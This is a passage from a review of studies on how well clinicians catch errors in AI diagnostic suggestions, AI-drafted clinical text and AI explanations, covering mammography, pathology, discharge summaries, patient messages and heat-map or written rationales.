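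The 81 readings that both the pathologist and the AI got wrong may be the bigger problem for human confirmation. A reviewer is most useful when they make mistakes on different cases from the AI. If both find the same slides difficult, making the reviewer more independent will not help many patients, because the reviewer's own opinion is also wrong.

### Reviewers who resisted

Some reviewers are hard to mislead. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reader was either a commercial AI system or one of five radiologists. Four other radiologists then acted as second readers and could accept the first reader's marks, dismiss them or add their own. In half the cases, they knew whether the marks came from an AI or a colleague.

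The second readers were more sceptical of the AI. Comparing first readings that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reader was the AI, mainly because the second readers dismissed its false alarms. Telling them that the first reader was an AI increased the share of cases in which they corrected an error from 13.6% to 19.1%. (These are shares of all cases, including those with nothing to correct, so they are not catch rates. For AI and human first readers together, the second readers corrected 49% of false alarms and 38% of missed cancers.)

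They also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly flagged, but none that a colleague had flagged. This is consistent with reviewers being more willing to object to an AI, but no better at telling when it is wrong. The final decisions were less accurate when the AI read first (80.8% compared with 85.0%), because it raised more false alarms than the second readers could clear.

The second readers dismissed 63% of the AI's false alarms over large calcium deposits but only 21% of those over benign masses. A product's overall catch rate can therefore hide kinds of error that reviewers rarely correct.

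Reviewers' expectations may explain part of the contrast with Dratsch's experiment. Sossavi and colleagues gave the second readers a one-page summary of the AI's performance and common failures. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions in a row, and Schlicker's participants had heard that the AI was 96% accurate. None of these experiments compared different introductions, so this is a guess, but it agrees with Lijo's finding that reviewers check less when they believe errors are rare.

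Advanced radiology residents also resisted wrong AI estimates in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026). Twenty residents read 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk, and chose what to do next. When the estimate was wrong, the accuracy of early-stage residents' choices fell from 77% to 45%. Advanced residents scored 91% with correct estimates and 89% with wrong ones.

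The advanced residents had an easier job than a radiologist reading images, because their cases were written descriptions in which someone had already identified the abnormality. The wrong estimates were also far off, by 33 to 80 percentage points. In Pesapane's study, where the wrong suggestions were off by only one category, experience gave much less protection against them.

In endoscopy, overriding the AI did more harm than good. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* examined how doctors use AI to assess Barrett's esophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. After seeing the AI's suggestion, doctors reached the right diagnosis in about 74% of decisions. In 16% of cases, they disregarded a correct suggestion and got the diagnosis wrong. If both figures are shares of all decisions, the AI alone was right about 85% of the time, and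 the doctors corrected about 36% of its errors and rejected about 19% of its correct suggestions. At those rates, and assuming all wrong diagnoses are equally harmful, review by doctors helps only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time.

### From the laboratory to the hospital

A hospital cannot assume that its staff will catch the same share of errors, because some features of these experiments probably make the catch rate look too high and others too low.

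In most experiments, the AI errs much more often than it does in practice. It was wrong on 30% of the test cases in Dratsch's experiment and on half of all labels in Schlicker's, and it missed a cancer in 23% of cases in the eye-tracking study. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a review of 447,676 real screening examinations, reports missed cancers in about 0.12% of them, even at the strictest setting for flagging a scan. People usually object more readily when errors are common, so the experiments probably overstate how often clinicians catch errors in practice. The overstatement may be small, given how few of Schlicker's participants noticed that the AI was failing.

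Disease is also far more common in test sets than in screening clinics. Half of the mammograms in Pesapane's study showed cancer, while only about 0.5% of the women in the Swedish mammography trial had it. Sossavi and colleagues warn that this may make readers more vigilant and inflate the number of errors they correct. That seems right for missed cancers, but readers could correct fewer false alarms, because someone who expects cancer in half the scans has good reason to believe a false mark.

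Simulated systems also distort the results. If researchers choose which outputs to falsify, some of the errors will fall on easy cases, where a competent doctor can see that the suggestion is absurd. The lung pathology trial suggests that real errors cluster on cases that doctors also find hard. Invented errors therefore probably exaggerate the catch rate, unless the researchers make them plausible, as Pesapane's team did. Participants who have used a simulated system for an hour also lack the trust that builds up over months of good performance, which probably makes them more alert than doctors in clinics.

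On the other hand, these experiments may underestimate what doctors can catch, because the participants lacked clinical context. Sossavi's readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison, and Schlicker's participants never met a patient or saw vital signs. A doctor who knows that a patient is breathless has an extra reason to question a "normal" label. But the participants could also concentrate on one task. *Stuck on Suggestions* found that pathology experts relied more on the AI under time pressure, which is common in hospitals.

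Participants also know that researchers are watching them, and many will guess that the study is testing whether they notice the AI's mistakes. They are likely to check more carefully than usual and so catch more errors. However, Sánchez points out that readings in Dratsch's experiment had no clinical consequences. Some participants may have accepted suggestions they would have questioned if a patient's treatment had depended on the answer.

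These experiments are more likely to overstate than understate how often clinicians catch cancers that AI misses, because in practice the rarity of errors, familiarity with the system and time pressure all make misses harder to catch. It is less clear whether the catch rates for false alarms are too high or too low. The experiments did not measure the size of these biases, so adding them up cannot settle either question.

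AI can help less with colonoscopy in everyday practice than under controlled conditions. In one randomized trial that Sánchez reviews, software that highlights possible polyps raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. Watkins, Ladabaum and colleagues (2024) report in *Exploring human–artificial intelligence interactions in a negative pragmatic trial* that several trials under everyday conditions, including their own, failed to reproduce such gains.

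## Do clinicians notice errors in text that AI writes?

A discharge summary describes a hospital stay for the patient's next doctor. When an AI system drafts one, the reviewer has dozens of claims to accept or reject, compared with one when the system labels a heart sound "abnormal". In the same summary, the reviewer may correct a wrong dose, overlook an invented appointment and add a new mistake.

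In recent studies, reviewers caught from about 16% to over 80% of errors. Some kinds of error are much easier to see than others, and it probably also matters whether the reviewer knows the patient.

### One draft, many claims

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a language model makes mistakes in clinical notes. The model wrote 450 notes from transcripts of primary care consultations, and two doctors compared each note with its transcript, sentence by sentence. They looked for omissions of relevant information and for hallucinations, which are statements that the model's sources or the facts do not support. They classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

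Of the sentences in the notes, 1.47% contained a hallucination, and fewer than half of those were major. The average note had 29 sentences, so there was about one hallucination for every 2.4 notes and one major hallucination for every five. A reviewer would have to check an average of about 155 sentences to find each major one.

Omissions were more common, with about two major ones for every three notes, and they take more work to find. A reviewer can look for hallucinations by checking whether each of the note's 29 sentences is true, but looking for omissions requires going through the consultation, which averaged 110 sentences, and deciding whether each one belongs in the note. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, also suggests that omissions are hard to identify because the reader has to notice what is missing.

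A doctor who has just seen the patient will often check the draft from memory. This is quicker, but if the AI leaves out a penicillin allergy that the patient mentioned and the doctor has forgotten it too, nothing on the screen will prompt the doctor to look again.

(The averages come from 18 versions of the software, some of them poor. With one of the better prompts, 25 notes contained one major hallucination and ten major omissions. Some of the authors work for Tortus AI, a company that makes such software.)

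Errors in AI-written text can also sound as plausible as the truth. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, an AI summary attributed an increase in a patient's diabetes medication to "worsening control". The full record showed that the dose went up because the patient had tolerated 500 mg of metformin, and that nobody had yet repeated the blood test. Worsening control is an ordinary reason to raise a dose, so only a reader with the record could tell that the summary was wrong. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* found that more than a quarter of the references that models supplied on neurocritical care matched no real publication, though many of these had plausible authors, journal titles and page numbers.

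Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, divides checking an AI's medical answer into three steps. The physician must check whether the cited sources exist and contain the information, whether the AI interpreted them correctly, and whether its conclusion follows and suits the patient. Following a citation is easy, but judging the conclusion may require reading the studies and working out the answer again, which takes about as much work as doing the task without AI.

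### Wrong advice about a diagnosis

Physicians who have studied the weaknesses of language models still follow wrong advice from them. Qazi and colleagues showed this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial published as a preprint in 2025 and in NEJM AI in 2026. The 44 participants, all registered to practise in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training in what the models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

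Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients from written descriptions, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as conventional references. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers added deliberate errors to the recommendations for three of the six patients.

The main outcome was a score for diagnostic reasoning. Three physicians who did not know which group a participant was in graded the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Participants' top diagnosis, scored separately, was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones, an adjusted difference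 of 18.3 points.

Those averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because they cover all six patients and only three of the recommendations were wrong. If both groups did equally well on the other three, physicians chose the right top diagnosis only about 62% of the time when given wrong advice. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the figure was probably lower for physicians who read the wrong advice.

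The trial had no group without access to ChatGPT's recommendations, so the gap could partly reflect the help that the error-free group got from correct ones. Ashoo also concludes from the trial that training made no difference to automation bias. The trial cannot show that, because every participant had the training. (Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, went on to test a possible remedy.)

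### Looking for hallucinations

The lowest catch rate comes from a September 2026 study in npj Digital Medicine, which tested whether junior clinicians could identify hallucinations in medical information that GPT-4o generated for simulated patient encounters. Ashoo reports that they detected 15.8% of the hallucinations and that 13% of the clinicians found none.

The clinicians were no better at catching errors when the clinical stakes were higher, where catching them matters most. Ashoo cautions that the result may not apply to experienced physicians, and in Dratsch's experiment very experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many wrong mammogram grades as inexperienced ones.

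Clinicians who have only the text can do little better than guess whether it is accurate. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study of 20 emergency physicians and trauma surgeons at four German hospitals. Each read four medical research abstracts that GPT-5 had written and said whether they would act on them. Half of the abstracts were accurate, while the rest made false claims with plausible explanations.

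The physicians would have acted on 31 of 40 accurate abstracts and 23 of 40 false ones. If a refusal to act counts as a rejection, they caught 43% of the false abstracts and wrongly overrode 23% of the accurate ones. They were only 1.9 times as likely to reject a false abstract as an accurate one, compared with 13 times for the weaker reviewer in the earlier example. If the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful, review of this quality reduces errors only when more than about 35% of the abstracts are false. The 80 ratings are also too few to rule out that the physicians could not tell false abstracts from accurate ones at all.

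The physicians were more willing to act on abstracts that seemed accurate, precise and well structured, but they gave true and false abstracts nearly the same ratings for these qualities and for grammar. A doctor reviewing a discharge summary is in a better position to notice errors, because the doctor can check the patient's record and may have treated the patient.

### Messages to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area to review 18 AI-drafted replies to simulated patient messages and edit them as needed before sending. Four of the drafts contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them as a misspelled drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that treated a child's ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication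 of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that doctors missed, on average, 66.6% of the errors in AI-written drafts. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and only one doctor corrected all four drafts that contained errors. Five noticed that a draft had missed ketoacidosis. Nonetheless, 90% said afterwards that they trusted the AI's drafts, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

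Every doctor worked from AI drafts, so the study cannot show how many would have recognised the ketoacidosis when writing their own reply. Some might have missed it anyway, as often happened in the lung pathology trial. But doctors writing their own reply have to decide what is wrong with the child, a step they can skip if they are given a draft about stomach viruses and just check its tone.

AI drafts may also be more likely to miss an emergency than to misspell a drug name. In *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, Shryock reports that a Dartmouth study of 146,000 real conversations between patients and their doctors found that AI-drafted replies frequently skipped follow-up questions. A doctor can easily fail to notice a missing question, even one whose answer would have revealed an emergency.

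### Discharge summaries

Results with discharge documents have been more reassuring. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a randomized trial in a paediatric emergency department. Staff assembled some children's discharge documents from standard templates, while for other children a language model wrote a draft and a doctor reviewed it. The researchers randomized 153 children and analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts.

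The doctors removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements the model had added (82%), but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly (27%). Yesil suggests that doctors easily spot claims the chart doesn't support but overlook plausible misreadings of medical shorthand. For instance, "BS normal" could refer to bowel sounds or breath sounds, and either would be plausible in an examination record.

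Twenty of these 44 errors remained after review, but none of the 117 final records had a discrepancy that raters considered seriously consequential. This suggests most of the remaining errors were minor. It is weaker evidence that serious errors are rare, because finding no serious discrepancies in 58 AI-drafted records is compatible with a true rate of up to 5%.

At NYU Langone Health, trainee doctors edited pairs of hospital-course summaries, one written by a physician and one by a language model. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* gives the number of admissions as 100. Senior doctors then compared the edited versions. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* reports that they found the AI-drafted summaries more complete and similar in overall quality to the physician-drafted ones. They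 also found more confabulations (invented or distorted details) in the AI-drafted summaries, a difference of about one point on a ten-point scale. Most were minor, and the senior doctors attributed many to awkward wording or events in the wrong order.

William Small, who led the study, told Becker's that AI can convince clinicians that what it puts in front of them is correct. Automation bias is one possible reason for the extra errors. Another is that the trainees caught the same share of errors in both kinds of draft, but the AI drafts contained more of them to begin with. A comparison of the edited versions cannot separate the two. (NYU has since linked every fact in a draft to the note it came from.)

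In a ten-week pilot at Stanford Health Care, 11 hospital doctors received a new AI draft of each patient's summary every night. They used the drafts in 57% of cases, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. They rated 100 of the 1,274 drafts for safety and judged that 88% had no potential for harm even without editing. They noted omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. They considered one draft likely to cause moderate harm, but two independent investigators decided it posed no risk.

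The doctors who gave these ratings also used the drafts. Errors they overlooked did not lower the ratings, so the 88% is only as reliable as their ability to catch errors. Their impressions were too favourable in at least one respect. More than 65% thought the system saved them time, although the average saving of 2.9 minutes per summary was not statistically significant.

Review can also make AI drafts less complete. In a South Korean experiment, six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 cases by hand and later edited AI drafts for the same cases. Independent physicians scored the results out of five. JUCM, an urgent-care journal, reports that the average completeness score was 4.03 for the handwritten notes and 4.34 for the unedited drafts, and that editing lowered the drafts' score to 4.23. Some of what the physicians cut may have been clutter, but cutting useful material was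 equivalent to a wrongful override.

### Why edit counts do not measure safety

Hospitals rarely have a list of the errors in each draft, so they may be tempted to judge the review by how much the reviewer changes. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* notes that researchers studying AI-drafted replies commonly measure message length and edit distance, the amount of change between the draft and the final text.

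Doctors can edit an AI draft and still miss errors in it, so a high edit rate doesn't show that they are catching them. In the paediatric trial, the doctors edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts but left 16 wrong abbreviations in place. In the study of patient messages, at least 65% of the 20 doctors missed each error, but only 35% to 45% sent the erroneous draft unedited. So for each error, at least four doctors edited the message and left the mistake in it.

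A low edit count is as ambiguous as the agreement rates in the Utah prescription pilots. At NYU, the trainees made over 20% fewer edits to the AI drafts than to the physicians' summaries, but the edited AI versions contained more confabulations. Approval rates are ambiguous too. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* reports that doctors approved 92% of AI-generated summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70% of those written by clinicians. The AI summaries were also less likely to contain potentially harmful omissions or inaccuracies, which is better evidence of safety than the approval rate.

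Many edits have little to do with errors. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians often correct details such as names, doses and test results, but they also turn paragraphs into lists and move information between sections. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that when clinicians replaced passages, they added hedging more often than they removed it. An added "possibly" could correct an overstatement in the draft or reflect the clinician's usual style.

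Clinicians' personal habits also make edit counts noisier. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) found large differences between clinicians in how heavily they edited the same type of section, especially the history of the patient's illness. A hospital's average number of edits could therefore fall just because a different doctor was on duty.

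Some edits also make the document worse. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) uses a language model to classify clinicians' changes to AI-drafted discharge summaries, and warns the model that an edit may introduce a new error or add information that the patient's notes do not support. Counting edits as a sign of careful review would include these changes. Calculating a catch rate requires comparing the original draft and the final version with the patient's record, and counting which errors disappeared.

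### The errors that get through

| Error in the AI's text | Who reviewed it | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures that nobody performed | Emergency physicians in South Korea | 5 of 6 physicians |
| Unsupported additions to discharge documents | Paediatric emergency doctors | 82% |
| False claims in research abstracts | Emergency physicians and trauma surgeons | 43% |
| Four errors in replies to patients | Primary care doctors | About 33% |
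| Wrongly expanded abbreviations | Paediatric emergency doctors | 27% |
| A missed case of ketoacidosis (one of the four errors above) | Primary care doctors | 25% |
| Hallucinations in simulated encounters | Junior clinicians | 15.8% |

The studies differed in their reviewers, tasks and definitions, so most of these rows are not directly comparable. The paediatric trial provides the most direct comparison of the two kinds of error, because doctors in the same department reviewed both in the same drafts.

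Doctors seem to be good at noticing invented events when they know what happened. The top row comes from *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, which reports the South Korean experiment. One AI draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied, and every physician except the least experienced removed them. They had all written their own note on the case beforehand, so the splint would have surprised them. The junior clinicians who caught 15.8% of hallucinations were reading about simulated encounters and had less experience. Either difference could help explain why they did so much worse than the paediatric doctors, even though both groups were looking for unsupported statements.

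Doctors find it harder to notice when the AI changes the meaning of something true, for example by using a wrong abbreviation or giving a false reason for a dose change. Negations made up 30% of the hallucinations that Asgari and colleagues found, and they may be equally hard to spot because a single word can reverse a finding.

Such errors may become a larger share of the total as models improve. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) found that prompting models to reason step by step usually reduced hallucinations. Physicians who examined the remaining hallucinations attributed 64% to 72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or timing, rather than gaps in knowledge. If better models stop inventing details such as splints but still confuse the order of events, reviewers could catch a smaller share of errors even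 if they are just as careful.

Omissions are the hardest errors to assess, because a doctor may leave out the same things as the AI. The South Korean audit found six omissions in the 50 AI drafts. Six physicians had also written notes by hand for those cases, and 21 of their 36 notes left out the same item as the AI draft. The researchers took this as a sign that the missing details were not critical for safety. That is plausible, but the physicians and the AI may instead have overlooked the same important details. Doctors can notice some omissions when asked to look for them, and those at Stanford did so in a quarter of the drafts they rated.

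Human review has worked much better on notes made with an older technology, speech recognition. *For the record* cites evidence that review cut clinically significant errors in these notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. This is probably because speech-recognition software often produces a word that makes no sense in its sentence, which a reader can notice without opening the patient's record. Language models rarely make this kind of error.

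Even so, most of the errors that reviewers miss probably do little harm. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) examined GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits. Only 33% were free of errors, but the average error scored 0.57 out of 7 for potential harm, and only three errors, counting those by an older model, scored 4 or more. The number of hallucinations is somewhat inflated, because the study's list of errors includes 15 cases in which the model filled in words redacted from the original notes. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. A reviewer who catches a third of all errors may therefore leave most patients unharmed, but the result for high-stakes hallucinations gives no reason to think reviewers are better at catching dangerous errors.

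## Do explanations help reviewers reject wrong advice?

Developers often add explanations to an AI system's output, hoping that reviewers will notice when the output is poorly supported. In many experiments, explanations have made people more willing to follow the AI. Few experiments have found that explanations lead doctors to reject more wrong advice. The clearest successes come from tasks where the explanation lets people quickly check the answer.

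An explanation can be good in three ways. Suppose an AI system labels a heart recording "abnormal" and adds that there is a whooshing noise between the first and second beats.

- A faithful explanation reports what actually drove the model's output. This one is faithful if the model responded to the whoosh, but not if it responded to the hum of a recording device that the hospital uses mainly for very sick patients.
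- A plausible explanation sounds right to the reader. Most doctors would find this one plausible, because a whoosh can be a sign of a faulty valve.
- A checkable explanation lets the reader test the output against evidence with less effort than redoing the task. This one becomes checkable if the software also marks the moment of the whoosh, so that the doctor can replay two seconds instead of the whole recording.

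### How the main kinds of explanation are made

Heat maps are common in medical imaging, and many come from a method called Grad-CAM. An image model first converts a scan into grids, each recording how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the scan. Grad-CAM calculates how much the score for a diagnosis would rise if each pattern were slightly stronger. It then adds the grids together, giving more weight to the patterns that would raise the score more, and stretches the result over the scan as a coloured layer. The chest X-ray model in *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) uses seven-by-seven grids, so each smooth-looking heat map starts as 49 squares.

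A heat map shows where the model found something, but not what it found. A glow over the bottom of the left lung looks the same whether the model responded to an infection or to a tube. Some methods are also unfaithful. Kayser and colleagues cite work from 2018 by Adebayo and colleagues, who replaced models' learned settings with random numbers. Some methods drew much the same map afterwards, so those maps revealed little about what the model had learned. (Grad-CAM's maps did change.)

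Feature scores suit models that work from a list of measurements, such as age, temperature and blood pressure. One method, SHAP, adds a patient's measurements to the calculation one at a time and measures how much each changes the output. It then averages the change over every order in which it could add them. Another, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's data and fits a simple formula to the model's outputs for them. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) points out that both methods only approximate the model's reasoning, so they may misrepresent it. A doctor can check that the patient's temperature is 39°C, but cannot easily check whether the fever should add 12 points of risk or four.

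Software can also retrieve past cases that resemble the new one. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a system that retrieved only cases with the same label as the AI's prediction. If the AI mistook a harmless mole for a melanoma, the reviewer would see similar melanomas but not the harmless moles that might look even more like the new case.

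Kayser's model first chose a finding and then generated a written rationale to go with it, using what it had learned from sentences in real radiology reports. That training makes the rationale plausible but does not ensure that it is faithful. In the dermatology study, one model made the predictions and another, GPT-4V, wrote the rationales, so GPT-4V could supply reasons for diagnosing a melanoma but could not report the other model's reasons.

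A model's explanation can also misstate the reasons for its answer. Kayser and colleagues cite tests in which Atanasova and colleagues inserted words that changed a model's answer and found that its explanation did not always mention those words.

| Kind of explanation | Is it faithful? | Is it plausible? | Is it checkable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | Partly, depending on the method | If the colour falls on a relevant area | The reviewer can look at the area, but must still interpret it |
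| Feature scores | Approximately | If the scores match what the reviewer expects | The measurements are, but their scores are not |
| Similar past cases | Not necessarily | Usually | By eye, with some effort |
| Written rationale | Often impossible to tell | Usually | Only where it refers to something the reviewer can look up or see |

### When two explanations disagree

Two methods can explain the same output differently even if neither is wrong. For example, a model might put a patient's risk of sepsis at 90% if they have low blood pressure, high lactate (a warning sign in the blood) or both, and at 10% if they have neither. One patient has both.

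One way to score the two measurements is to replace each in turn with a normal value and see how far the risk falls. SHAP instead adds the measurements in both possible orders and averages the effect of each. The first one added raises the risk by 80 points and the second has no further effect, so each gets a score of 40.

| Method | Score for low blood pressure | Score for high lactate |
|---|---|---|
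| Replace one measurement at a time | 0 | 0 |
| SHAP | 40 points | 40 points |

Both sets of scores are correct but easy to misread. Two zeros might lead a doctor to conclude that the model ignored blood pressure and lactate, although they account for the whole warning. A doctor who sees two scores of 40 might expect the estimated risk to fall by 40 points if the blood pressure recovered, but it would stay at 90%.

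The methods disagree because they measure different things, so neither agreement nor disagreement between them is evidence about whether the warning is right. The doctor still has to examine the patient to find out whether they have sepsis.

### Good explanations of bad advice

Kayser and colleagues tested how the quality of an explanation interacts with the quality of the advice. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays. For each one, an AI system suggested a single finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant said whether it was absent, possibly present or definitely present. The suggestions were right 70% of the time. Twenty came with no explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written rationale, and 20 with both.

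Three radiologists had rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained, which is separate from whether it was faithful or plausible. The researchers used this rating to split the explanations into a better and a worse half, which gave four combinations.

| | Worse explanation | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | "Revealing": the AI wrongly suggests a partly collapsed lung, and the poor explanation helps participants notice | "Misleading": the AI wrongly suggests bleeding in the lungs, and the good explanation persuades participants to agree |
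| Correct advice | "Confusing": the AI is right that the patient has inhaled food or fluid, but the poor explanation makes participants doubt it | "Convincing": the AI is right about pneumonia, and the good explanation helps participants to agree |

A wrong suggestion can have a good explanation because the explanation may describe something that really is in the image. A shadow in the lung could be blood or infection, so an accurate description of it supports either diagnosis.

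Averaged over all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four types of display. But when the advice and the explanation were both good or both bad, participants who saw a heat map and a rationale were about four to six percentage points more accurate than those who saw no explanation. When one was good and the other bad, heat maps reduced accuracy by 4.9 points.

Written rationales on their own made participants more likely to agree with the advice. When the advice was wrong, accuracy with a rationale alone was 6.2 points lower than with a heat map alone and 7.3 points lower than with both. In the "misleading" combination, participants agreed with the wrong advice about 10 points more often than when they saw no explanation. The tendency to agree helped when the advice was right but its explanation was poor, and accuracy was then 6.6 points higher with rationales than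 with heat maps. Adding a heat map to a rationale may have helped because it showed participants where on the X-ray to check the claim.

These results do not show how much explanations would help in a hospital, because the researchers chose the X-rays so that good and bad explanations were about equally common. In the study, wrong advice usually had worse explanations, a pattern that helps reviewers reject it. In practice, the effect would depend on how often a particular product gives a good explanation for wrong advice, which its developer may never have measured.

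### Heat maps that exposed a biased model

Explanations should be most useful when a model has learned something absurd. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

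Participants first assessed two patients without AI and were right 73.0% of the time. They then assessed six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the participants also saw heat maps.

| | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
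|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps reduced the damage by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heat maps may have undone up to about two-thirds of the damage, but not all of it.

The heat maps gave participants a strong hint by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to Malcom and Smith in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. To benefit, a participant had to notice that the colour lay over bone, realise that bone has nothing to do with pneumonia, and ignore the prediction. Anyone who did so could have returned to about 73% accuracy without knowing how the model worked. But AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7%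 of participants did not know AI could be systematically biased against groups of patients, so many may not have been looking for this kind of fault.

Heat maps can also fail to help when the model is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% when they saw its predictions. Adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant, even though the neurosurgeons had already seen the scans twice.

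### What doctors look at and what they like

One possible reason for these results is that doctors do not examine explanations closely when it matters. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues put eye-tracking glasses on 19 intensive care doctors and asked them to treat a mannequin in a simulated ward. The doctors prescribed fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure, as they would for a patient with sepsis. A screen then showed an AI recommendation, which was sometimes deliberately unsafe, along with four explanations, and the doctors could change their prescription.

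The doctors fixed their gaze on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the recommendation was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the difference came from looking at the recommendation itself. They fixed their gaze on each explanation an average of 94 times in the unsafe cases and 75 times in the safe ones, a gap that could be due to chance in such a small study.

The researchers used the same explanations for the safe and unsafe versions of each case, so nothing in the explanations revealed that a dose was dangerous. The doctors had little to gain from looking at them for longer, so the study does not show that doctors ignore explanations in a crisis.

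The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness on average, but their rating of each type was unrelated to how much they looked at it. Kayser's participants liked written rationales most and heat maps least. They thought the system with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with rationales, but both were right equally often.

Doctors can also fail to notice that an explanation is wrong. In *Painting the black box white* (2022), Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues asked 44 cardiologists and trainees to read 20 heart tracings with a simulated AI system. A cardiologist had secretly written the system's explanations and made 40% of them wrong or partly irrelevant. Participants did not rate these significantly lower than the others for clarity, appropriateness and usefulness. Participants who rated the explanations higher also changed their diagnoses more often, mostly for the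 better but sometimes for the worse. A hospital that chooses a product because its doctors like the explanations may therefore be choosing the most persuasive product.

### Written rationales and their readers

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found that misleading AI explanations significantly reduced novice medical students' accuracy compared with no AI, while correct explanations did not significantly improve it. They randomized 111 students to work with accurate explanations, plausible but misleading ones, or no AI. The students answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, according to *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*. Among students given misleading explanations, confidence also did not indicate which answers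 were right.

The trial shows that bad AI assistance is harmful, but not how much of the harm came from the explanations. Measuring that would have required another group that saw the same wrong answers without explanations.

The dermatology study by Xu and colleagues compared AI advice with and without explanations, among both lay people and clinicians. In the first part, 623 members of the public judged whether 12 skin images showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI classified ten images correctly and two incorrectly. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence, while others also saw a heat map, similar images or a written rationale.

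| What lay people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With a heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| With similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| With a written rationale | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Every kind of explanation made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong, and written rationales had the largest effect. Compared with a prediction alone, a rationale raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. Rationales would therefore improve overall accuracy if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. The gain comes from greater trust in the AI, which also makes people less likely to catch a melanoma it has missed.

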